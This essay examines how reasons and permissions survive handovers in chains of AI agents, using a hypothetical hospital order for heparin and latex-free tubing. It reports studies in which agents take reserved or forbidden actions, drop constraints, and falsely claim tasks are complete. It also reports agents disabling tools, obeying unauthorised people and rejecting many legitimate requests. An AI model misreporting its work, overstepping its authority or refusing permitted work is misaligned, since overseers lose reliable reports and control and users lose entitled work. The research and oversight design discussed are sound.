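A manager who delegates to an experienced clerk can leave a lot unsaid. The clerk has picked up the hospital's habits and knows that orders for newborns need care, and the manager can check by asking whether the clerk sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal cannot rely on any of this with an AI agent, and so must put distal reasons into words before the agent starts, in a document they call a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, what to weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when to hand a decision back to a human.

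*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposed a predecessor of this idea, the "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add the values and social norms that a system has to respect, and would require the system to stay within those boundaries. A normative agenda also covers what the agent should do inside the boundaries, including which purpose comes first.

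An agenda for the heparin order could be quite short:

- Purposes: Restock the newborn unit with weak heparin before its supply runs out. The right strength matters more than speed, and speed matters more than price.
- Limits of authority: Order at most four weeks' supply, from approved wholesalers only. No agent may accept another drug or strength, or permit another agent to do so.
- Considerations: The patients are newborns, and stronger heparin could give them an overdose. Nurses pick up vials in a hurry, so packaging that resembles a stronger product is dangerous. Other hospitals need this drug too.
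- Triggers: Stop and contact the duty pharmacist if weak heparin is out of stock, if a supplier proposes a substitute, if a confirmation omits the strength, or if delivery would come too late.

The ban on other strengths would have prevented the overdose if it had reached the warehouse agent and the agent had obeyed it. The considerations cover cases that no one foresaw. Suppose the usual manufacturer redesigns its boxes so that the weak and strong vials look almost the same. The purchase is within the limits and sets off no triggers, but an agent that knows why packaging matters has grounds to ask the pharmacist.

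Considerations can also overturn a default. In the secretary example, the agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media unless the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Nobody can list all such exceptions beforehand, so Baum and colleagues expect the principal to review what the agent did, discover unstated commitments, and revise the agenda for the next round.

They make three demands on the technology that holds the agenda and applies it:

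- It must be able to express reasons and their exceptions. An ordering system that stores only product codes fails this demand even if every code is correct, because it keeps the pharmacist's conclusion and discards the reason.
- People must be able to inspect the agent's conduct against the agenda, over many actions as well as one at a time. A million written justifications that no pharmacist could get through would not be enough.
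- Changes must take effect promptly and reliably. This is harder in a chain, where an old version may survive in a subagent's saved instructions or the wholesaler's customer file.

An agenda that meets these demands has no effect unless something makes the agents respond to it, such as their training, restrictions on their tools, or outside controls that halt an order. Baum and colleagues also warn that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies regulators without changing what the agents do. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems do not yet meet the three demands in any substantial sense, and that organisations should put off high-risk uses until the systems do. This advice would still allow low-risk uses, such as letting a hospital's agents buy paper towels.

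### When the supplier's agent follows the supplier's reasons

The hospital's agents must follow the hospital's agenda, but the warehouse agent was following the wholesaler's substitution policy. That policy is reasonable for most products on most wards, where a substitute today is better than the exact item next week. There are at least three ways to judge what the agent did.

The strictest verdict is that tracking failed, because the chain did not respond to the most important reason, the danger to newborns. This verdict keeps attention on the person who could be hurt, and no company can avoid it by showing that its own procedures were correct.

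But the strict verdict is demanding for suppliers. A wholesaler cannot adopt every customer's reasons, because customers compete for scarce stock and some want things they should not have. If the sales agent did whatever served the hospital's purposes, the hospital could persuade it to skip a credit check or hand over another hospital's heparin. An independent supplier is useful partly because it can refuse. The strict verdict may also imply that the pharmacist loses control whenever a supplier acts on a legitimate reason of its own.

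A more lenient approach judges each company's part of the chain separately, so the hospital's agents should track the hospital's reasons and the wholesaler's agents should track the wholesaler's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that several people, or even a company, can have meaningful control over a system. The approach also fits how firms deal with each other when humans do the work, and each firm can test its own part without seeing inside the other's. It is consistent with the argument from roles too, because people on both sides have recognised duties.

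Every part can then pass while the whole chain delivers an overdose. As with the secretary agent's refusals, each step makes sense on its own terms, but nobody at either company would endorse the outcome. The approach also gives firms a bad incentive to outsource. If the hospital's own agent ignored the newborns, the hospital would have failed, but the same behaviour could count as a success if the hospital had outsourced that step to a firm with different priorities.

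The remaining option is to require the whole chain to follow rules that the companies share, such as medicines law and the contract between them. Road traffic works roughly this way. Drivers don't need to know each other's destinations, but they must all stop at a red light. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to obey all the traffic rules, and sometimes unwritten conventions too, but not necessarily one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Following such rules still counts as following human reasons, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat laws and norms as expressions of what policy-makers and societies intend. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly applies the theory to traffic, with the aim of keeping people in control while reducing the driver's active part.

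Shared rules have a great advantage, because both sides can know them in advance and check them afterwards. But the rules can be bad. If the wholesaler's standard terms permit substitutions, a chain that followed the contract perfectly would still send the strong vials, and the newborns had no say in that contract. A rule is also only a summary of somebody's reasons, so it may give no guidance, or the wrong guidance, in a case its writers did not consider.

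Shared rules still seem the best standard for a handover between companies, as long as they protect the reasons that matter most to the people who could be harmed. Inside each company, agents can follow their own principal within those rules. The strict verdict is useful for testing the rules. Before relying on a contract, the hospital should ask whether a supplier could comply fully and still send something dangerous to the newborn unit.

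On this standard, the verdict on the heparin order depends on the contract. If the contract prohibited substitutions on the hospital's orders, the wholesaler's part of the chain failed to track a reason the wholesaler had agreed to respect, even though the request didn't mention the newborns. If the contract allowed substitutions without asking, the warehouse agent did what both companies had accepted. But the chain as a whole still failed, because the hospital had sent an order for newborns through a channel that could not convey the pharmacist's most important reason. The hospital would then need to change the contract or have the pharmacist confirm such orders with a person at the wholesaler before they ship.

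## Testing whether the last agent still follows those reasons

Once the hospital has decided which reasons its chain should follow, it can test whether the chain follows them. Tracking depends on what a system would do if a reason were different, so the hospital can change one reason at the start of the chain, keep everything else the same, and see whether the final action changes.

To test the tubing order, the hospital needs a copy of the chain and a practice version of the supplier that records orders but ships nothing. In the practice catalogue, the cheapest tubing that fits the pump contains latex, and a more expensive one does not. Both come from approved suppliers and cost less than 20,000 euros for the quantity needed. The hospital submits the officer's request twice, with and without the words "latex-free". The chain should order the latex-free tubing when the request includes those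 words and the cheaper tubing when it doesn't.

If the chain orders the cheap tubing both times, the requirement got lost on the way. If it orders the latex-free tubing both times, no patient is at risk from this order, but something other than the officer's requirement produced the right result. The subagent may favour a certain brand, for example, and would order latex tubing if that brand switched to latex. The cheapest tubing in the catalogue must also contain latex, because otherwise the chain would pass even if the requirement had been lost.

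The hospital can also change a fact at the far end of the chain. In the heparin order, the pharmacist's request stays the same while the wholesaler's stock changes. When the weak vials are in stock, the chain should send them, and when they run out, it should stop and contact the duty pharmacist, as the hospital's normative agenda requires. Li and Wang (2026) used this principle to build bank compliance tasks in *Governance at the Boundary*. Lowering a company's shareholding from 26% to 24% changes what the bank's agent ought to do, so an agent that always gives the same answer must fail one version.

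The test should include a few changes that should make no difference, such as a different name for the officer who sends the request. Otherwise a chain that behaves erratically could seem responsive. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) similarly recommends pairing cases in which nothing relevant has changed with cases that warrant a new decision, to reward "responsiveness to reasons rather than resistance to change".

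If a supplier doesn't offer a practice version of its agent, the hospital can build a stand-in, but the test then covers only the hospital's part of the chain. The results also go out of date when anyone changes a model, an agent's instructions or a tool.

### How many runs to do and how many failures to allow

A language model can act differently on identical inputs, so one pair of runs proves little. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, begins with this variation between runs and with methods for comparing results item by item. For the tubing order, the hospital can run both versions many times and calculate:

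response = Pr(latex-free order, given that the officer asks for it) − Pr(latex-free order, given that the officer does not)

A response close to 1 means the requirement controls the outcome, and a response close to 0 means it has no effect. If the chain orders latex-free tubing in 96 of 100 runs with the requirement and in 10 of 100 without it, the response is 0.86. But the four failures could hurt patients, while the ten unnecessary purchases only cost money, so the hospital should look at both rates as well as the difference.

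Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If that rate is f, the chance of n correct runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the hospital can rule out any failure rate for which that chance is below 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Correct runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even if all 20 test runs are correct, the failure rate could still be almost 14%. Some published experiments use similarly small samples. When Li and Wang tested the model gpt-4.1-mini, it lost one relevant fact out of 30 in a pipeline of agents and one out of 18 with an orchestrator and subagents. These are rates of 3% and 6%, but a standard 95% interval for the second rate is about 1% to 26%, so the comparison doesn't show which arrangement is safer for that model.

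Running one order 299 times also gives good evidence only about that order, so the hospital needs to test a range of orders, with different products and different ways of stating the requirement. Repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so Sun and colleagues calculate uncertainty over whole tasks.

The hospital should decide how many failures to allow before it sees the results. Suppose it places 400 orders a year in which latex matters. A 1% failure rate would mean four wrong deliveries. If storeroom staff check the labels and catch three of the four, one box of latex tubing reaches a ward each year. Someone with a duty to those patients should decide whether that is acceptable, because statistics can't settle it. One mistake with newborns' heparin could kill, so the hospital may decide that it can't run enough tests to justify trusting the chain, and have a pharmacist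 confirm every order.

The test should also set a limit on unnecessary stops, because an agent could avoid delivering the wrong tubing by refusing every order. Li and Wang include cases in which the agent must not raise an alarm. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both how often its agents complete the work correctly and how often they violate a requirement.

### How small losses add up

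If each hop keeps a requirement with probability 0.95 and the hops are independent, the requirement survives five hops with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a check after each hop catches and repairs four in five losses, only a fifth of the 5% gets through, so each hop keeps the requirement with probability 0.99.

| | After five hops | After ten hops |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 77% | 60% |
| Check that catches four in five losses | 95% | 90% |

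An order with several requirements is more likely to lose one. The tubing had to be latex-free, come from an approved supplier and cost no more than 20,000 euros. Without checks, the chance that all three requirements survive five hops is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. For a single requirement to survive ten hops 95% of the time, each hop would have to preserve it 99.5% of the time.

Four in five is a plausible catch rate for a good check. Chen and colleagues had an orchestrator list a user's requirements in a form that software could test and then compared the final decision with the list. On the same runs of a small model, ordinary software caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, and a language model caught 59.0%. At the lower rate, the ten-hop figure in the table would be 81% instead of 90%. These rates are only a rough guide, because the researchers checked the last decision, not every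 hop, and some of their runs included deliberate tampering. The remaining errors came from the list, and no violating decision got through when the researchers supplied a correct one.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, particularly if all the agents run on one model, because they may misread the same phrase in the same way. In the extreme case, the model handles 95% of orders perfectly and always loses the requirement in the other 5%. The requirement then survives in 95% of orders for any number of hops, which is better than the table suggests. But the same orders fail every time, so repeating them doesn't help, and a check by the same model catches none of the failures. A check that uses ordinary software or a different model is less likely to miss them.

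The calculation also treats every handover as equally risky, but experiments suggest that the first is often the riskiest. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 70% of lost constraints disappeared at the first handover, whether the chain had one level of supervisors or three. The person or agent that writes the first brief therefore deserves more scrutiny than a constant rate of loss would imply.

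### What happens to requirements in experiments

Xu and colleagues gave agents 600 harmless office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. For instance, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it, even though it had a fax tool. Across five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. Hierarchies of supervisors and workers did so in 11.7%, though they also finished more of the work. The hierarchies' rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three.

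Xu and colleagues think the deeper hierarchies did worse because they created more opportunities to act after a constraint was gone. Losing more constraints doesn't explain the difference, since most disappeared at the first handover. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model, lost the constraint in 44.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. But the all-Sol teams took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led a team of Nano workers, that figure rose to 24.9%. A hospital that tested its orchestrator and its subagents separately could miss this problem.

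A requirement can also be weakened even when the handover still mentions it. Sun and colleagues studied office tasks with a missing approval, such as sending a vendor summary outside the company before a security review. A reviewing agent always noticed the problem. When the handover repeated its finding in full, the next agent never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handovers had weakened the finding, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. One model simulated these rounds in a single response, so the summaries did not come from a chain of separate agents. In one example, the handover still mentioned the approval but called it a formality. Writing "latex-free if possible" in the tubing order would similarly turn a requirement into a preference.

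Limits on how to use a fact may be lost more easily than the fact itself. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tracks 72 such limits, including warnings that something is unconfirmed, through handovers. According to Chen and colleagues, the handover summaries kept the facts but dropped the limits. In the same way, "fits the pump, material not checked" can be shortened to "compatible".

An agent may also follow prohibitions less often as its own conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a Mistral model obeyed one "do not" rule 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 20% at the twenty-fifth, while it followed its "do" rules at least 93% of the time. However, compliance with several other prohibitions barely fell, and a Qwen model often ignored one of the "do" rules. The hospital could still test whether agents keep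 following "material: silicone" more reliably than "no latex".

Lost information can make an agent too cautious as well as too lax. In Li and Wang's bank tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters lost no relevant facts when it worked alone, but it lost 9 of 16 in a pipeline and 22 of 26 with subagents. The bank failed to investigate when the missing fact was a warning, and raised a needless alarm when the fact would have cleared the customer. The subagents found more relevant facts than the single agent but failed to pass most of them on. The model performed poorly overall, so these rates may not apply to stronger models.

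### When handovers work well

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefs containing twelve facts through six hops. A strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, and lost none when instructed to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word. A small, 1.5-billion-parameter model kept between 61% and 82%.

Zeng contrasts this with an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. The results may differ because Zeng's agents only had to copy a message, while agents in that kind of pipeline had to transform it. Agents in a purchasing chain do both. They copy quantities, but they transform a ward's needs into a product search, and "latex-free" became "compatible" during that step.

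Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name halfway along chains of the small model, and the wrong name was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Once the subagent has reported "compatible", later agents can't restore the missing requirement by copying the report more accurately.

Going back to the original record can recover what a handoff note leaves out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), eight agents took turns in a game with hidden rules, each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models tested, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, learned less this way than a single agent that remembered all eight turns. Between 19% and 48% of what they gained from experience was lost when passed on through the notes. Changing agents did no harm if the new agent received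 the full record.

Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list changed little. For the hospital, this suggests giving each agent the officer's original request and having it write the next brief from that request. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they checked every action against the user's original request. Unauthorised actions fell for every combination of models, and the share of completed tasks fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

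### When agents misreport what they did

The counterfactual test should examine the order the practice supplier receives, because an agent's own report may be wrong. Jarmak describes tests in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found it had solved only 44% of the problems.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents false reports in a live setting. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. The paper describes eleven case studies of failures. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged systems, used up resources in endless loops and spread unsafe practices to other agents.

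In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. For example, an agent could report deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In a delegation chain, the next agent would probably accept such a report and continue.

The study was exploratory, and many of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It describes five cases in which agents behaved well. In one, an agent refused to help forge an email, and in another, an agent refused to tamper with data. People started most of the agents' actions and often had to fix technical problems, so these agents were less independent than agents in a purchasing chain might be.

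Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that represent different people or organisations. They sorted the failures in more than 2,500 runs, with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, into 20 types. Agents sometimes dropped or altered price ceilings and approval requirements when they delegated work. In one contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no record of any approval. The researchers found that agents went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim only when the system forced them to.

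An unreported failure can mislead as much as a false report. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an agent could not open a page on the World Bank's website and did not report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending it back to the same page. The subagent in the tubing order also did not report that it could not search by material.

### Agents that query doubtful requests

According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, safety training and standing instructions create a "zone of indifference" in which current systems comply uncritically. A model carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule, and ordering tubing doesn't break one. The paper proposes that agents should question ambiguous requests, which it calls "dynamic cognitive friction".

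Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work. They gave agents different instructions and the same 64 handovers, most of which had weakened the finding that approval was missing. Without further guidance, the agents took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. An instruction to check for authorisation reduced this to 1.6%. An instruction to ask for human approval reduced it to zero, as did restoring the full finding in the handover.

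But the instructions specified what kind of problem to look for. An agent looking for missing approvals might never check whether "compatible" covers latex, and the hospital can't list every such question in advance. Asking also doesn't correct the handover, so the next agent to use it faces the same risk. If the question reveals a missing requirement, someone should correct the brief as well as the order.

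The question must also reach someone who knows the answer. If the subagent asks an orchestrator that has lost the requirement, the reply may only make the mistake look deliberate. The answer must also affect what happens next. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, a security agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway.

Too much caution also causes problems. Chen and colleagues tested a stricter check that could refuse a request before the agents began work, and it rejected between 11% and 46% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. Staff who deal with constant false alarms may start approving everything. The hospital can measure excessive caution by adding an ambiguous order to its test, such as "suitable tubing for the allergy ward", and comparing how often the agents query it with how often they query a clear one.

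### Locating the error in the heparin order

A failed test shows that the chain missed a reason but not where. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure in the oversight of an agent, and each suggests a different explanation of the heparin overdose.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it could have happened in the heparin order |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal leaves out or misstates a reason | The pharmacist named the newborn unit, but nobody at the hospital prohibited substitutes |
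| Translation | The technology does not put the reason into a form the agent can use | The hospital prohibited substitutes, but the ordering system had no way to express this |
| Compliance | The agent's behaviour does not follow the reason | The subagent's brief mentioned the newborn unit, but its request to the wholesaler did not |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agents' conduct with the reasons | Earlier requests also left out the newborn unit, and nobody noticed while the weak vials were in stock |

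To tell these apart, the hospital can replay the order one step at a time. It might start with the request to the warehouse agent, adding that the heparin is for newborns and that no other strength is acceptable. If the agent stops instead of sending strong vials, it can respond to the reason, and the hospital should look further up the chain. If the agent still sends them, either it is ignoring the reason or the wholesaler's software is removing the reason before the agent sees it.

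The next step is to give the subagent a brief that includes the same information. If the subagent then includes it in its request to the wholesaler, the original brief was probably inadequate, and the hospital should examine how the purchasing agent wrote it. If the subagent still leaves the information out, the staff should check whether the order form has anywhere to put it. Each replay needs many runs, for the same reasons as the original test.

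The hospital may well find more than one failure. For example, someone may have forgotten to prohibit substitutes, and the order form may also have had no way to include the prohibition. Correcting only the instructions would then leave the newborns at risk, so the hospital should repeat the whole test after each fix.

Baum and colleagues hold the principal responsible for poor specification and careless inspection, and the provider of the system responsible for failures of translation and compliance. They don't extend this to chains of agents. In the heparin order, the agent that fails to comply might belong to the wholesaler, run on another firm's model and follow instructions that a contractor wrote, so the type of failure doesn't show which of them should be held responsible.

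## Passing permissions down the chain so they can be checked

Even a well-tested chain will sometimes get an order wrong, so the hospital should also limit what each agent can do. It can give every agent a credential that lists its permissions, which the next system can check before acting. Ideally, the credential would also show who granted each permission and which agents it passed through. Current technology can limit agents fairly well inside one organisation, but it offers only weak evidence of where a permission came from once the work passes to another firm.

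### Access tokens

The pharmacist could let the purchasing agent order from the wholesaler by giving it the password for the pharmacist's account. The agent could then do anything the pharmacist can do there until someone changed the password. An access token, a short piece of data that software sends with each request, is safer because it can limit the agent to placing orders with one wholesaler for the next hour.

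OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, is nearly two decades old. People use it to let an app read their calendar without giving it their password. An authorisation server, which at the hospital would be part of the staff login system, issues the tokens. It normally signs each one digitally, so the wholesaler can confirm which server issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) compares many access tokens to cash because anyone who steals one can often use it. A safer kind works only with a secret key that the rightful software holds. This protection is particularly useful for agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents' tokens tend to last longer than those for human sessions and to pass through more intermediaries, such as tool servers and subagents.

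An agent that reuses the pharmacist's token is impersonating the pharmacist. The wholesaler's records then show an order from a member of staff, with no sign that software placed it. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) argues that most systems of agents still work this way. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. The alternative is a token that names both the person and the agent.

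### Token exchange and the "act" claim

The method for creating such tokens comes from RFC 8693, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2020. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards. RFC 8693 describes how software can swap one token for another, and the heparin order might use it like this:

1. The purchasing agent holds a token that allows it to act for the pharmacist. It starts a subagent to find a supplier.
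2. The subagent sends the hospital's authorisation server the existing token, along with a credential that proves its own identity. It asks for permission to order from the wholesaler.
3. The server checks both and applies the hospital's rules. If it approves, it issues a new token that still names the pharmacist but adds the subagent.
4. The subagent presents the new token to the wholesaler.

After two hops, from the pharmacist to the purchasing agent and then to the subagent, a simplified token would look like this:

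```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.wholesaler.example",
  "sub": "pharmacist-417",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796482800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-search-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Each line of a token is called a claim:

- `iss` is the issuer, here the hospital's authorisation server.
- `aud` is the audience, the service that should accept the token. A different wholesaler should reject it.
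- `sub` is the subject, the person whose permission the agents are using.
- `scope` is what the token allows, in this case creating orders.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. This token expires at 15:00 UTC on 5 December 2026.
- The outer `act` names the current actor, the subagent that is making the request.
- The inner `act` names the actor before it, the purchasing agent.

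The list of actors therefore runs from the latest to the earliest. If the sales agent exchanged this token for another, the new one would have three layers, with the purchasing agent still innermost.

### What the list of actors leaves unproved

Under RFC 8693, a service that controls access may consider only the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed just for information, so the wholesaler has no basis in the standard for accepting only orders that began with the hospital's purchasing agent.

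The list is also only as trustworthy as the server that wrote it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that a server can copy earlier actors into a new token without authenticating them again. The purchasing agent signs nothing to confirm that it gave the subagent this work, so a compromised server could invent the handover. The list may also not match any real sequence of handovers, a problem identified in 2026.

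Even an accurate list leaves out the limits that applied at each hop. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the receiving service gets the final permission but can't determine whether agents narrowed or widened it along the way. The wholesaler would receive the same `orders:create` token even if the pharmacist had authorised only one order of weak heparin, or the purchasing agent had permission only to compare prices.

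Liu and colleagues also note that the standard has no step for pausing a handover to ask the person for consent. An agent may therefore pass the pharmacist's permission to another agent without the pharmacist's knowledge.

### Proposals to repair the list

Engineers have proposed many fixes, but so far they are drafts. An IETF draft expires after six months unless renewed, and an individual can submit one without the IETF's endorsement. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, a participant, had counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation. Fletcher asked for "a more capable delegation mechanism than sub and act.sub", but others wanted the group to agree on the problem first.

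The main proposals differ in who vouches for each hop and who can check the evidence. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers two levels of evidence. In a "declared" chain, everyone trusts the authorisation server to have kept the list of agents correctly. In a "verified" chain, each agent also signs a statement about its own step, and the server adds to the token a running code that ties the steps together.

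Either kind of chain can disclose the whole list, a selection from it or only the current actor. A wholesaler may not want every customer to know which warehouse companies it uses, and the hospital may not want suppliers to know which staff order which drugs. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) warns that detailed records of delegation could let services link a person's activities and infer what that person was trying to achieve. But a service can't apply a rule about earlier agents if it can't see them.

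Liu and colleagues propose keeping the `act` claim and adding a separate record for each handover. The record names the two agents and the time, and it can include the limits on the permission. The authorisation server signs it, and the agent that hands over the work can sign it too, so that neither could forge the record alone. The server can also pause a risky handover, such as one to an unfamiliar agent or another organisation, until the user approves it.

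Each record also has an optional field for describing the task in ordinary language. The signatures cover this text, so the purchasing agent could write "weak heparin for the newborn unit" and the wholesaler would know that nobody had changed it. This could help the warehouse learn what the order is for, since neither of the main protocols for handing over tasks has a dedicated field for purpose. But an agent may leave the field empty, and a recipient may read it and still ignore it.

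*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the server that adds an agent to the list also sign a receipt for that hop. Each receipt contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so replacing an old receipt breaks the chain. The wholesaler can then check a hop using the signature of the server that recorded it, even if another server issued the current token. Even a complete set of valid receipts doesn't show that the current permission applied at the earlier hops.

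A dishonest server can issue false receipts, so *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) adds evidence from the agents. The subagent would sign a statement that it took part and requested a token for this wholesaler. The wholesaler can check this statement directly because it travels inside the token, whereas in a verified actor chain the server keeps the agents' signatures. The statement covers which service the subagent may contact, but not which drug it may order.

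| Proposal | Authors | Who signs for a hop | Limits at each hop | Version and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared actor chain | Prasad and colleagues | Nobody separately; the server vouches for the list | Not included | Version 01, 17 December 2026 |
| Verified actor chain | Prasad and colleagues | The acting agent; the server keeps the signature | Not included | Version 01, 17 December 2026 |
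| Delegation chain | Liu and colleagues | The server, and optionally the agent handing over the work | Included when the parties choose | Version 00, 8 December 2026 |
| Actor receipts | McGuinness | The server that adds the agent | Not included | April version, expired 29 October 2026 |
| Actor-signed hop proofs | McGuinness | The agent that joins the list | Only the service it may contact | Version 00, 5 January 2027 |

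The delegation chain would be most useful for preventing a bad order, because only it can carry detailed limits. The agents' signatures matter more if the hospital and the wholesaler dispute whether a handover took place. Both are worth having, but they protect only recipients that require them. As McGuinness acknowledges, a server that invents a handover can leave out the agent's proof, and a wholesaler that accepts tokens without that proof gains no protection.

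### Narrowing permissions at each hop

The rule that each hop may narrow a permission but never widen it is called attenuation. If P₀ is the set of actions that the principal allows and Pₖ is the set that remains after hop k, the rule is:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

Each set of permissions must fit inside the one before it. In the tubing order, the purchasing officer allows the orchestrator to spend up to 20,000 euros on latex-free tubing from approved suppliers. The subagent only compares offers, so it should be allowed to read prices but not to spend. If the chosen tubing costs 18,400 euros, the orchestrator should let the supplier charge the hospital once, for that product and no more than that amount. An agent with such a narrow permission can't spend the rest of the money even if it misreads its instructions.

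The supplier also must be able to check that the rule held. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026) notes that often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later hop from exceeding an earlier hop's limits, so an outsider has to trust the issuer. If the token included the limits from every hop, the supplier could confirm for itself that 18,400 is less than 20,000.

Other limits are harder to compare. One organisation may call a permission "ward consumables" and another "class B supplies", and software can't tell which is narrower unless the organisations have agreed on definitions. Otsuka and colleagues identify this lack of a shared vocabulary as one of two main obstacles to enforcing attenuation. The other is that no widely used token format carries the chain in a form others can verify.

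Many systems also grant permissions too broadly to begin with. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that an agent that had logged in to a Model Context Protocol server could use every tool on it, without a separate check for each. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains that the protocol's July version refined how software finds and validates authorisation servers. The hospital should still test whether an agent with permission to compare prices can call a tool that places orders.

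Asking the authorisation server for a new token at every hop could become a burden when an orchestrator starts dozens of subagents. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent instead use its own key to sign a narrower token for the next agent. The receiving service would then check the whole series of tokens. This would save time, but the hospital's server would no longer process each handover, so staff would need another way to monitor handovers as they happen.

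Attenuation also doesn't limit total spending. If the orchestrator gives two subagents permission to spend 20,000 euros each, neither has more than the orchestrator had, but together they can spend 40,000. One agent could also overspend by using its token twice. The hospital can divide the budget among the agents beforehand, or have its payment system keep a running total and refuse any purchase that would exceed the limit. The drafts offer little help with this, because Liu and colleagues cover only single lines of delegation and leave branches that rejoin for future work.

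Some permissions in a chain don't come from the principal. In the heparin order, the wholesaler let the warehouse agent substitute stronger vials, so narrowing the pharmacist's permission wouldn't have prevented the substitution. The hospital could issue a token that authorises payment for weak heparin only, but this would stop the wrong shipment only if the dispatch program checked the product against the token before releasing the boxes. Otherwise, the hospital might have good grounds to refuse the bill, but the wrong drug would already have reached the ward.

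### Signed payment mandates

Payment systems need particularly clear evidence of what a customer approved. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, under which agents carry signed statements called mandates. In the original design, an intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent will make when the customer isn't present. A cart mandate records the customer's approval of particular items at a particular price. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved.

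An intent mandate might allow an agent to buy latex-free tubing for up to 20,000 euros before Friday. The officer's signature on these terms gives the supplier better evidence than an ordinary token, which shows only that a server granted permission to create orders. If the supplier charged 25,000 euros, both sides could see that the charge exceeded the mandate.

A mandate can accurately record an approval that was a mistake. The officer could overlook the missing latex check in a cart as easily as in a tool call, and the signature would then make the mistake look like an informed choice. The hospital could reduce this risk by showing the original requirements next to the cart and marking any that nobody has confirmed. A label such as "Latex-free: not checked" would be easier to notice than a missing word in a product description.

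A mandate for a purchase also doesn't determine how another company fills the order. Even if the pharmacist had signed for weak heparin at the right price, the warehouse agent could still have sent the stronger vials under the wholesaler's substitution policy.

### Withdrawing a permission

Suppose the pharmacist notices the missing information a minute after the subagent sends its request, and the hospital cancels the purchasing agent's token. This may not stop the subagent. RFC 8693 treats each token exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. The wholesaler may also have exchanged the hospital's token for one of its own for internal use, and the hospital's server has no direct control over that token.

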